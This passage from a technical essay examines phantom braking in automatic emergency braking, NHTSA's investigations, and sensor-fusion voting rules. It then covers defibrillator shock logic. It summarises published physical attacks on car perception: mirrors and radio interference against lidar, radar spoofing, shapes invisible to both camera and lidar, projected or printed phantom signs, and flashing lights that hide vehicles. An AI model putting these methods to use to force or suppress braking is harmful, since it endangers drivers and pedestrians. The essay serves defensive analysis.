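The conservative action is the available response that would do the least harm, at worst, if the model were wrong. On an otherwise empty road, braking is the conservative action because a needless stop wastes a few seconds, while a missed one can kill somebody. When there is traffic behind, whether it still is depends on the distance to the following vehicle.

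Suppose a car brakes at 0.7 g from 80 km/h for no reason. Another car is following one second (22 m) behind and can brake equally hard. If the following driver reacts in 1.1 seconds, they run into the stopped car at about 20 km/h. If they take half a second longer to react, they hit it at a closing speed of about 40 km/h. With a two-second gap, they would have stopped in time in either case.

The people inside a car are much better protected than a pedestrian. NHTSA (2024) estimated the injury risks for both when it rejected most of the carmakers' objections to the standard. When one car runs into another at a closing speed of 16 km/h, the chance of a minor injury is about 22% and the chance of a death about 0.1%. A pedestrian hit by a car moving at less than 8 km/h has a 75% chance of a minor injury and a 1% chance of a serious one. NHTSA warns that its low-speed figures for cars are imprecise,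 but the gap is wide.

Braking is usually the conservative choice when no one can check the car's decision first. Exceptions include having a motorcyclist close behind, or a loaded lorry that needs much more room to stop. These situations are uncommon in everyday driving, but an attacker can wait for one before triggering the brakes.

The case for automatic braking is strong when its effects are averaged over ordinary traffic. NHTSA estimates that FMVSS 127 will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It also cites estimates from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, that AEB halves rear-end crashes and cuts pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%.

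NHTSA's estimate of these benefits doesn't count any extra harm from false braking. The agency had too little data to say how often cars brake falsely, so it assumed that the new standard would not change the rate. It argues that this hardly matters because the benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs. On those figures, extra rear-end crashes would have to wipe out about 94% of the benefits before the rule stopped being worthwhile. That margin is reassuring about accidental errors, but it doesn't apply to deliberate attacks, whose number depends on attackers rather than on traffic.

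### Complaints about phantom braking

When a car brakes for something that is not there, drivers call it phantom braking. NHTSA has investigated it in several car models, and the agency's files are the main public record of the effects of false stops.

The largest of these investigations into AEB covers Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA had upgraded it that April to an engineering analysis, the stage required before the agency can demand a recall. In its notice, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be connected. Another investigation by NHTSA (2025) covers the Honda Insight and Passport. In December 2024, NHTSA (2024) upgraded an investigation of the 2018 and 2019 Volkswagen Atlas, then continued with the 2019 model alone.

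| Vehicles | Number on the road | Reports | Crashes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | 156,376 | 264 | 2 |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2019 only | 101,066 | 187 | 1 |

In the three broader groups, there were reports about between one and two vehicles in every thousand, and reports of a crash for about one in 100,000. These are not accident rates, because many drivers never report a brief false stop, while those who crash have more reason to, and some of them may wrongly blame the brakes. The counts also do not account for how far the cars had driven. They show that false braking sometimes ends in a crash, but give little indication of how often. NHTSA says it lacks the data to quantify how frequent false stops are or how they unfold.

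Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system and its limits. Many of the drivers said that dealers could not reproduce the false braking, or told them that the car was working normally. A deliberate attack would also be hard to recognise, because a driver whose car had braked for a crafted pattern would probably get the same answer, particularly if the attacker had since removed the pattern.

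By far the most reports concern Tesla, but they are about cruise control and Autopilot, which are separate from AEB in those cars. NHTSA (2026) closed its investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars on 29 June 2026, after about 25,900 reports and no identified crashes. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, and the driver then pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows on the road.

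Those figures correspond to anything from 0.15 g, which is gentle, to 0.9 g, which is an emergency stop. The events were all short, and the cars kept moving. NHTSA concluded that the gap to the vehicles behind had not shrunk enough to cause a collision. This suggests that false braking does much less harm if the car or its driver ends it within a second or two. But when the danger is real, AEB usually has to brake to a standstill, so a manufacturer cannot simply limit it to two seconds.

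Reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla's software updates in early 2022, which were meant to reduce unexpected slowing, may explain part of the fall. NHTSA also noted that complaints tended to rise after news coverage, which is another reason not to read the counts as rates. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists.

### The dispute over false braking

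The carmakers' main objection to FMVSS 127 is that a car that must never touch the target will have to brake earlier, so it will brake unnecessarily more often. Their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. The Alliance submitted a simulation in which a car had to respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian stepping out from behind parked cars. It argued that a driver following the car could not react that fast and would probably hit it.

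According to Toyota, a system can learn to allow for a bend in the road or a row of parked cars, but it cannot determine what the driver in front intends to do. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who often change course to avoid a collision themselves, by which time a car that brakes early has already begun to stop.

NHTSA called these arguments largely speculative. The Alliance's simulation showed that a false stop could lead to a rear-end crash, which nobody disputed, but it did not show that false stops would become more frequent under the new rule. NHTSA argued that a well-designed system would not brake falsely, especially if it had more than one kind of sensor and kept updating its estimate as the vehicle approached. It also cited an IIHS test at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to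 56% in 2024.

Both sides are partly right. With the same sensors and model, braking earlier does cause more false stops, because the system acts on weaker evidence. But a better detector can reduce both false stops and failures to brake, so the carmakers' trade-off may not appear in the figures. A manufacturer could achieve the rise from 10% to 56% either by improving detection or by braking sooner. To find out which happened, someone would have to measure collisions avoided and false stops on the same cars. Even a detector that improved on both measures might be no harder to fool with a crafted input.

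Toyota and Volkswagen also asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. With braking at 0.7 g, this would let a car start braking only about 0.6 m later than if it had to stop completely, or 25 milliseconds later at 80 km/h. The allowance would mainly help manufacturers by passing cars that narrowly fail to stop in time. The best car in NHTSA's 2023 tests made contact in only three runs, each time hitting a braking vehicle ahead at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA refused the request, estimating that low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause 2,192 more minor injuries and one more death a year.

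NHTSA and the Alliance also disagreed about who should deal with false braking once the cars are on the road. NHTSA wants to handle it case by case, by investigating defects and having manufacturers recall the cars. The Alliance thought this unfair if the rule itself caused the false braking, and gave the example of early air bags, which injured people because the standard at the time required them to inflate so forcefully. NHTSA replied that FMVSS 127 does not require a car to brake for an empty road, so a car that does so has an engineering fault.

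On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers two more years to comply with its automatic emergency braking mandate. The deadline would move from September 2029 to September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Early tests of 2025 models had shown that they still struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. The proposal would also add a procedure for checking that a car detects its own malfunctions.

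NHTSA therefore attributes the delay to cars that still fail to brake when they should and hit things. It has not said that the carmakers were right about false braking, but it is now asking the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops. Neither side could produce that evidence in 2024.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance groups, objected the same day. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to prepare and 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the government is postponing this rule while speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which depend on automatic braking.

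The 90% figure is weaker support than it looks, because much of that equipment was installed under a voluntary pledge by 20 manufacturers that demanded little. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) explains that a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. IIHS notes that many current models do far better, but having AEB does not show that a car can avoid a pedestrian at night. The advocates have a stronger argument about the harm of waiting. Based on NHTSA's own estimate of the lives the standard would save, a two-year delay would mean roughly 700 preventable deaths if manufacturers improved nothing before the new deadline.

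## What redundant sensors stop, and what they do not

A redundant sensor measures the same thing as another sensor, independently of it. If a pattern on the back of a lorry makes a car's camera model overestimate the distance to the lorry, a radar may still measure that distance correctly. The car then has two different distances and needs a rule for choosing between them. That rule largely determines whether an attacker who controls one sensor can force a stop, prevent one, or do neither.

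### How cameras, radars and lidars fail

A camera records colour and fine detail, so a model can use its images to tell a pedestrian from a post or to read a sign. It does not measure distance, so the model has to estimate that from the image. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' sensors, notes that cameras also work poorly in low light. A radar measures distance and speed from radio reflections and works well in fog and rain, but it is much less precise about an object's direction and shape.

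Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses:

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A lidar pulse reflected from 50 m away returns after a third of a microsecond, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 m. Many such measurements give a detailed three-dimensional outline of the scene, by day or night. But lidar does not record colour, and mirrors, wet roads and glossy paint can reflect its pulses away from the sensor.

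Because of these differences, the same glare or fog rarely misleads all three sensors. Many attacks also work only on certain sensors. A sticker changes how an object looks to a camera but hardly changes its shape, so it has little effect on lidar.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each sensor has its own detector, which reports an obstacle on 1% of clear roads and misses 5% of real obstacles, and the sensors' errors are independent.

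If the car brakes only when both of two sensors report an obstacle, it brakes needlessly in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%, of clear situations. But it misses an obstacle whenever either sensor does, which happens 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, false stops rise to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and missed obstacles fall to 0.05², or 0.25%.

With three sensors, the car can brake when any two agree. It then brakes falsely with probability

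3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. The same sum with 0.05 in place of 0.01 gives 0.73% for missed obstacles. Both rates are far better than those of a single sensor.

Now give the attacker complete control of one sensor, so that it reports an obstacle, or reports nothing, whenever the attacker wants.

| Rule for braking | False stops, no attack | Missed obstacles, no attack | False stops if one sensor always reports an obstacle | Missed obstacles if one sensor never does |
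|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 9.75% | 1% | 100% |
| Either of two | 1.99% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.73% | 1.99% | 9.75% |

If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker who controls one sensor can't force a stop at will but can suppress every stop. Braking when either sensor reports an obstacle has the opposite effect. Requiring two of three sensors to agree prevents both, though the attack still makes braking less reliable. If the compromised sensor always reports an obstacle, the car brakes whenever either of the other two does, so it has the error rates of the either-sensor rule. If the compromised sensor never reports an obstacle, the other two must agree, and the car misses 9.75% of obstacles.

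Adding a second sensor under an "either" rule can increase total harm, even though a missed pedestrian is much worse than a needless stop, because clear roads are far more common than pedestrians in the way. Suppose a car meets 1,000 clear situations for every real obstacle, and that a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed obstacle 50, as in the earlier example. For each real obstacle, a single sensor then causes 12.5 units of harm, "either" causes 20, "both" causes 5 and two of three causes about 0.7.

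A car can also brake gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and fully when both do. An attacker who controls one sensor can then force only gentle braking, but can also reduce a real emergency stop to gentle braking. A car travelling at 80 km/h that starts to brake 50 m from a stopped lorry hits it at 44 km/h if it brakes at 0.35 g, but stops with 14 m to spare if it brakes at 0.7 g.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that sensors miss obstacles independently. Suppose that each sensor misses 5% of obstacles, but that every sensor misses the same 1%, perhaps because of their shape. The "either" rule then misses 1.16% of obstacles instead of 0.25%, and the two-of-three rule misses 1.47% instead of 0.73%. An attacker who can build such an object defeats any voting rule.

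### What an independent sensor was worth in simulation

Chen and colleagues, who published the braking thresholds discussed earlier, also measured how much an independent sensor helps. In a driving simulator, they tested OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program that steers and controls speed using a camera. The car approached slower vehicles at 80 km/h in six situations, such as another car cutting in or the car ahead stopping suddenly. The attacks imitated patterns on the road or on the back of the vehicle ahead.

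The team changed the model's output directly instead of showing it actual patterns, using amounts that earlier experiments with patterns had produced. In a third of the 360 runs, they added 10 to 38 m to the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead. In another third, they altered the curve of the car's planned path by 3%, and in the rest they did both.

With no protection, all 360 runs under attack ended in an accident. Without an attack, OpenPilot still crashed in 12 of 120 runs, mostly when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The table shows the share of accidents under attack that each protection prevented. The command checks are fixed limits on what OpenPilot may tell the car to do.

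| Protection | False distance | False steering curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| AEB using the corrupted data | 19.17% | 40% | 25.83% |
| AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 40.83% | 41.67% |
| Driver and command checks | 45% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
| Driver, checks and AEB using the corrupted data | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50% |
| Driver, checks and AEB with an independent sensor | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

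When attacks falsified distances, AEB that shared the corrupted data prevented fewer than one in five accidents, while AEB with its own sensor prevented all of them. A car travelling at 80 km/h, 20 m behind one travelling at 48 km/h, will hit it in just over 2 seconds. If an attack adds 38 m to that distance, AEB using the false distance calculates a time to collision of 6.5 seconds, which is too long to trigger the brakes.

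A driver was a poor substitute for a second sensor. The simulated driver, who took 2.5 seconds to react, prevented 40% of these accidents. Even with a 1-second reaction time, the driver prevented only 53%.

Clean data did not help much if the software using it was poor. Another test used a small neural network trained to take over the controls when OpenPilot behaved oddly. The network received uncorrupted measurements and avoided nearly all the forward collisions, but it drove the car out of its lane in two thirds of the false-distance runs, so it prevented only 32.5% of accidents.

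AEB was also much less useful against the steering attacks, because it can brake but not steer. Whichever data it used, it still prevented about 40% of those accidents by stopping the car before it left the lane.

In the mixed attacks, a driver alone prevented 69.17% of accidents, but a driver with AEB and command checks prevented only 50 to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to AEB having priority over the driver, so that it overrode a driver who might have steered to safety. That explanation seems incomplete, because a driver with command checks but no AEB prevented just 38.33%, so adding AEB recovered part of the loss. Protections that help individually can interfere with each other, so a manufacturer has to test them together.

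The 100% is an upper limit, because the study assumed that nobody attacked the independent sensor. The false distances always made the vehicle ahead seem further away, so the experiment tested only missed braking, not attacks that force a stop. The roads were dry and bright in the main runs, and the driver followed fixed rules. The team notes that some real vehicles disable AEB when driver assistance is on, so it may not be available as a backup.

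### Why most sensor fusion is not a vote

Sensor fusion means combining information from several sensors. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and a rule compares their results, for example by accepting a camera detection only if a lidar detection overlaps it. The voting arithmetic describes late fusion. In early fusion, a single network receives low-level data from all the sensors and learns from examples how much weight to give each. Mid-level fusion merges the data after each sensor's own network has partly processed it.

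Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that rules for merging sensor data are easier to inspect, and engineers can write safety requirements into them, but a network that merges the data itself may be more accurate. In such a network, which sensor can overrule which depends on the training data rather than on an engineer's decision, and one sensor can end up dominating.

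This seems to have happened in the systems tested by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. They ran five published camera-radar models on recorded drives, corrupting one sensor at a time. Strongly blurring the front camera's images cut the accuracy score of both object detectors by about 25%. Deleting 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%, and adding 50% more false points cut it by 2 to 7%.

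The 25% fall may understate the problem. The scores levelled off at nearly the same value for almost every kind of strong blur, possibly because the detectors missed most of what was in front of the car and the remaining score came from the unblurred side and rear cameras.

Zhou and colleagues explain that detectors like these commonly find objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match one of them. False radar points therefore have little effect, but the radar also cannot reveal an obstacle that the camera has missed. An attacker who blinds the camera can prevent a stop almost as if the car had no radar. The three models that estimate distance were also much more sensitive to camera errors than to radar errors. In one, strong blur made the average error five times larger, while a 200% error in the radar's distances raised it by only 13%.

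That last comparison involves random damage, not inputs crafted against a particular model, so an attacker with the weights might find radar points that do more harm. The asymmetry is still large, and it also appears in simulated driving. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked only the cameras of two self-driving programs that also use other sensors, and the programs' driving scores fell by up to 99%. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each collision or traffic offence, so a car that stops and never moves again also scores badly. Corrupting only some of the images still caused severe failures.

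A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping the emergency brake's sensor and detector separate from the model that drives the car, as in Chen's successful test. Merging everything in one network may improve detection on ordinary roads, but it makes the second sensor no longer independent in the way the voting arithmetic requires.

### Attacks on radar and lidar

An attacker can also target the sensor meant to catch the mistake. Several attacks on lidar and radar require no knowledge of the model running in the car, so keeping its weights secret does not stop them.

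Ordinary mirrors can make a lidar report an obstacle that isn't there or miss one that is. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, placed mirrors costing about $60 near a test vehicle. When a laser pulse bounces off a mirror to another object and returns the same way, the lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 10 m away and the object is 5 m from the mirror, the lidar reports an obstacle 15 m away, behind the mirror. A mirror at a different angle deflects the pulses away from a real obstacle, such as a traffic cone, so the lidar receives no reflection from the obstacle.

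The team tested this on a real vehicle running Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, and the false obstacles could trigger emergency braking. The same cheap equipment can therefore cause braking or prevent it. However, the mirrors have to be in the right place, and a camera would not normally mistake one for a pedestrian. A car that braked only when its camera also detected an obstacle would probably ignore the false one, but the same rule would make the hidden cone more dangerous.

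In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed an antenna at five commercial lidars and found radio frequencies that disturbed the electronics inside. Depending on the signal, they could distort distances by up to 10 cm, remove points, add false ones or switch the lidar off. They added more than 16,000 false points to one lidar, over five times as many as earlier laser attacks had, and hid a chosen object from 5 m away. The attacker needs to know which lidar the car has and practise on a similar one, but does not need the model that interprets the points.

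The shutdown exploits a safety feature. Lidars monitor their own temperature, power supply and motor, and some turn themselves off when a reading suggests a serious fault. The interference causes such a reading in a healthy lidar, which then stays off until someone restarts it by hand. A shutdown is probably less dangerous than false points, because the car can detect that the lidar has stopped, exclude it from the vote and warn the driver. If a sensor sends plausible false data, the car still counts its vote.

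Radar is open to the same kinds of attack. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) built a transmitter that picks up a car's radar signal, works out the radar's settings and sends back false reflections. Most earlier attacks required the attacker to know those settings in advance. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio sensing, MadRadar can add a false object, remove a real one or make one appear somewhere else. The survey also describes mmSpoof, which alters a car's own radar signal and reflects it back, and which worked on commercial car radars from more than 100 m away.

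A second sensor is still useful, although these results undermine the assumption that an attack will leave it unaffected. An attacker who has to control a camera and a radar at the same moment needs more equipment and better timing than one who prints a sticker. The equipment also has to be near the car, so one transmitter can disturb only the vehicles that pass it, whereas anyone who knows a working sticker pattern can print copies and put them up in many places.

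### Fooling two sensors at once

Sensor fusion is based on the assumption that at least one sensor will be right. Cao and colleagues tried to break that assumption with a single object that neither a camera nor a lidar would detect. They started with an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and altered the shape of its surface. Changes in shape affect both the points a lidar records and the shading in a camera image, so the attacker doesn't need a separate device for each sensor or a way to synchronise them.

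The team needed gradients to find the right shape. They assumed the attacker had all the details of the model, and thought someone could get these by buying or renting a car and reverse engineering it. The search was the same as for a sticker, except that each change had to work on simulated data from two sensors.

The objects fooled the fusion software of two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and Autoware, in more than 91% of tests on recorded drives. A shape made for one system also worked on another about 75% of the time. The team then printed the objects. A lidar on a real vehicle missed one of them in 107 of 108 scans, and in a miniature scene with both sensors, the object went undetected at 85 to 90% of the positions tested. In a simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

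Cao's attack only suppresses braking and was not designed to fool radar, so a separate radar-based emergency brake might still stop the car. However, a plastic cone may reflect too little for radar to treat it as an obstacle. Cao and colleagues expected some crashes anyway, because emergency brakes at the time often failed and a car that does stop may be hit from behind. Radar may also be vulnerable to attack. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which physical objects interfered with camera, lidar and radar together.

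Two sensors can also agree and still be wrong. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance badly, so false lidar points anywhere along the same line of sight can match a real car in the image. Hallyburton and colleagues exploited this in 2022 in what they called a frustum attack. It can make a car appear much nearer or further away than it is while both sensors detect a car, so the system may underestimate or overestimate the time to collision. A rule that checks only whether the sensors detect the same kind of object will not catch this.

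Such work is still rare. Of the 48 studies in Khan's review, 7 examine attacks on systems that combine sensors, and only 4 of these coordinate attacks on several sensors. Many studies of a single sensor recommend fusion as a defence without testing whether it would have stopped their own attack.

In an experiment included in their review, Khan and colleagues inserted a pedestrian into a camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector gave the false pedestrian a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The detector was PointPillars, which the same paper lists among the methods that use lidar alone, so the camera image may not have affected the result. The test was also entirely digital. On a road, the attacker would have to project infrared light strong enough to get past the camera's filter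 and align it with the false lidar points to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, and a car at 80 km/h moves 1.1 m in 50 milliseconds.

### Projected phantoms

Some of the simplest ways to force a car to stop use pictures. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues call a flat image a phantom if a driver-assistance system treats it as a real object. They showed that the image needs to appear for only a fraction of a second. They tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a windscreen camera that warns the driver but does not control the car. When they hid a stop sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, Tesla's Autopilot stopped the car in the road.

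Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) reports that an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and that an eighth of a second was enough for the Mobileye device. At 30 frames a second, those flashes last about 12 and 4 frames. A rule requiring ten detections in a row would have blocked the shorter flash but not the longer one, and a driver could easily miss either.

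The researchers proposed a countermeasure that Security Affairs' *Fooling self-driving cars by displaying virtual objects* calls GhostBusters. RSA Conference's *Securing Tesla and Mobileye from Split-Second Phantom Attacks* describes it as four neural networks that judge whether a detected object is real. This is a "both" rule, since the car responds only if the detector finds an object and the checker accepts it. The car therefore misses more obstacles. If the detector misses 5% of pedestrians and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of those the detector finds, the car misses 5.95%.

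The checker makes an ordinary projection less likely to work. But it is also made of trained models, and if they run on the car, an attacker can extract them along with the detector and search for an image that fools both. An attacker might also use the checker to keep the car from braking, by making a real pedestrian look like a projection.

A second sensor provides redundancy only for what it measures. Radar or lidar can help check for a projected pedestrian, because neither would detect anything standing there. They don't help with a false stop sign on a billboard, because radar cannot read signs and the billboard is a real object. A map of known signs could contradict the camera, but it would also be wrong whenever road crews put up a temporary sign.

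Phantoms can also be printed. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) changed a winning number in a printed lottery advertisement from 35 to 30 and stuck the advertisement on the back of a car. A Mobileye 630 PRO in the car behind read it as a 30 km/h speed limit. The device also accepted signs in the wrong colours and signs projected onto the leaves of a tree, so it seems to have relied on shape alone. A printed sign stays in view, so waiting for more images does not reveal that it is fake.

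In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) designed a road painting that looks like a solid object from the height of a car's camera. They optimised it on one public detector, and in simulation it also fooled four others without access to their weights. The illusion became reliable only when the car was about 6 to 9 m away, depending on the detector, and they warn that this would force hard braking too late for a safe response. The short distance also limits the harm. A car doing 80 km/h covers 8 m in 0.36 seconds, and braking at 0.7 g for that long would slow it by about 9 km/h. The car would then be on top of the painting, and the danger would depend mainly on whether its software kept braking.

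### Flashing lights and remembered signs

A detector can miss an object even when nobody has crafted a pattern to hide it. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether flashing lights could have contributed to 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed a car with red and blue lights through the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems and ran four public object detectors on the footage. In one pair of images from a Tesla's camera, a detector's confidence score for the presence of a vehicle was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on.

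The detector's confidence rose and fell as the lights flashed, mostly in the dark. Software that tracks objects from one image to the next did not solve the problem. An attacker could buy such lights online and use them to hide a parked vehicle from the detector, which can prevent braking, without knowing anything about the model.

Feldman and colleagues did not have Tesla's detector, and they acknowledge that the crashes may have had other causes. Driver distraction was a primary cause. NHTSA told them that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. Tesla replied that hostile changes to the environment are outside the scope of its reward programme for reporting security flaws.

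The team's proposed remedy, Caracetamol, removes the flare from the image, runs a specially trained second detector on the result and combines its detections with those of the original detector. On two of the detectors, it raised the average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest values by 0.33. It adds detections without removing any, so it works like an "either" rule. This makes it harder to hide a vehicle but easier to create a false one.

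Radar is unaffected by flashing lights, but it would not necessarily have prevented the crashes. A parked fire engine is stationary, like a bridge or a steel plate, so software that ignores reflections from stationary objects to avoid false stops may ignore the fire engine too.

Cars can also get some redundancy from memory. Commercial systems commonly remember a sign and its position after detecting it, even if later images no longer show it. To hide the sign, an attacker has to fool the car in every image from the moment the sign comes into view. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* identifies this memory as one likely reason academic attacks succeeded far less often on commercial cars in its tests.

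Suppose a car remembers a sign after detecting it in a single image, and each image is independent. A sticker that hides a sign in 90% of images has about a 4% chance of hiding it in all of 30 images. But a false sign that fools the car in only 10% of images has a 96% chance of fooling it at least once in 30. This memory therefore protects against suppression but makes forcing easier, while requiring ten detections in a row has the opposite effect. A system can combine the two by waiting for several detections before it remembers anything. The study concerned signs, and the same memory would be harder to use for pedestrians because they move.

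### Cars that rely on cameras alone

Despite the case for independent sensors, the industry is shifting towards cars that rely on cameras, without radar or ultrasonic sensors, according to Feldman and colleagues. Shuvo and Hossain write that Tesla and other manufacturers depend mainly on cameras because lidar is expensive and different sensors are difficult to combine.

Security can also be a reason to leave sensors out. A transmitter like MadRadar cannot affect a car that has no radar. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle, adding the radar gives an attacker another way to stop the car. And if a fused model relies as little on radar as the ones Zhou and colleagues tested, removing the radar may not reduce protection much.

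If a car has only one kind of sensor, an attacker who fools it can make the car brake or keep it from braking. Having several cameras helps little, because they usually feed the same model and a pattern on the road is equally misleading from each of them. Sahu and colleagues propose a detector that compares overlapping views from three cameras, and also compares each camera's view with its previous frame. That should help against interference with one camera's electronics, or intermittent blur. But a painted object gives consistent images from every angle at which the illusion works, so the detector is much less likely to flag it.

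The closest evidence on automatic emergency braking is Chen's simulation, where braking that shared the camera's false distances prevented 19.17% of accidents and braking with an independent sensor prevented all of them. A camera-only car may prevent more than 19.17% if its emergency brake has a separate detector that makes different mistakes, but it is unlikely to prevent them all, because both detectors would depend on light from the same lens.

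Lidar is becoming more common in other cars. Jin and colleagues cite a forecast that manufacturers would release more than 119 models with lidar in 2023 or soon after. This makes a vote among three kinds of sensor more practical, but only if each one has a detector that can trigger the brakes without the camera's agreement. None of these experiments tested the same production car with and without its extra sensors against the same crafted input, so how much those sensors help on a real road is still unknown.

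## Implanted defibrillators: waiting and re-checking before a shock

An implanted defibrillator has more time to act than an emergency brake, and it uses part of that time for checking. It counts beats, classifies the fast rhythm, often tries painless pacing, and checks the rhythm again before it delivers a shock. Many false alarms end during those seconds, and an attacker's false signal has to last through them to cause a shock.

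### From the first fast beat to the shock

An ICD usually senses the heart through a lead, an insulated wire that ends in the right ventricle, one of the heart's two main pumping chambers. Each heartbeat produces a brief voltage there, typically several millivolts. In *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*, Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016) describe how their company's devices process this signal. The ICD amplifies and filters the signal and counts a beat when the voltage crosses a threshold. It then ignores the lead for 135 ms to avoid counting the same beat twice. The threshold starts high after each beat and gradually falls, which helps the device pick up the smaller signals that fibrillation produces.

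Suppose a patient's heart suddenly speeds up to 200 beats a minute, or one every 300 ms. A common setting requires 30 of the last 40 intervals between beats to be shorter than 320 ms, which corresponds to 188 beats a minute. If every interval qualifies, detection takes

30 × 0.3 s = 9 s

If ten of the 40 intervals do not qualify, detection takes about 12 seconds. Boston Scientific's devices use a timer instead. It starts when 8 of the last 10 intervals are fast, keeps running while at least 6 of the last 10 are fast, and otherwise resets to zero. With the timer set to 12 seconds, the device would treat the same heart rhythm after about 14.4 seconds.

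A fast ventricular rate is not always dangerous. Exercise speeds up the whole heart, and in atrial fibrillation, disordered signals from the upper chambers (the atria) can make the ventricles beat fast. So when the count ends, the device applies some or all of the following tests.

| Test | Points to a ventricular arrhythmia | Points to another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The rate jumps | The rate climbs gradually, as in exercise |
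| Regularity | The intervals are nearly equal | The intervals vary, as in atrial fibrillation |
| Shape of the signal | It differs from the patient's stored normal beat | It matches the stored beat |
| Comparison of chambers | The ventricles beat faster than the atria | The atria beat as fast or faster |

Zanker and colleagues explain that the device treats a fast rhythm unless these tests indicate that it should not. If it has no stored normal beat for comparison, it registers a mismatch, which also favours treatment. International guidance by Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019), *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, generally limits the tests to rates up to about 230 beats a minute. Above that rate, the device treats without them.

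The device often starts with pacing. Many ventricular tachycardias come from an electrical wave circling a scar. Pulses slightly faster than the tachycardia can reach the circuit before the wave returns and leave the tissue unable to conduct it. *A Single Shock During An Episode Of Ventricular Tachycardia* describes a default of eight pulses at 88% of the measured interval, which for this patient is one every 264 ms for about 2 seconds. Such pacing may stop 69% of episodes in which the intervals are longer than 240 ms. If any of the last eight intervals is shorter, the device skips pacing and prepares a shock.

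The battery cannot deliver a shock directly, so it first charges capacitors. Many devices do this during the pacing. The median charging time in one trial was 3.3 seconds, but a full-energy charge often takes 8 to 10 seconds, and longer as the battery ages. The patient in this example would therefore get a shock about 12 to 19 seconds after the tachycardia began. Before delivering the shock, the device checks five more beats and cancels it if four of them have slowed enough.

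If the shock fails, the device detects the rhythm again and delivers another, usually up to six in one episode. Detection is quicker after the first shock. The settings in *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators* require 18 of 24 fast intervals before the first shock but only 9 of 12 before each later one, so if the intervals are 300 ms long, the count takes 2.7 seconds instead of 5.4.

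Most patients need fewer than six shocks. In *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*, Boersma, Amin and colleagues (2026) followed patients whose lead lies under the breastbone, outside the heart. Shocks ended all 61 separate episodes that needed them. One shock was enough in 57 of these episodes, and none took more than three.

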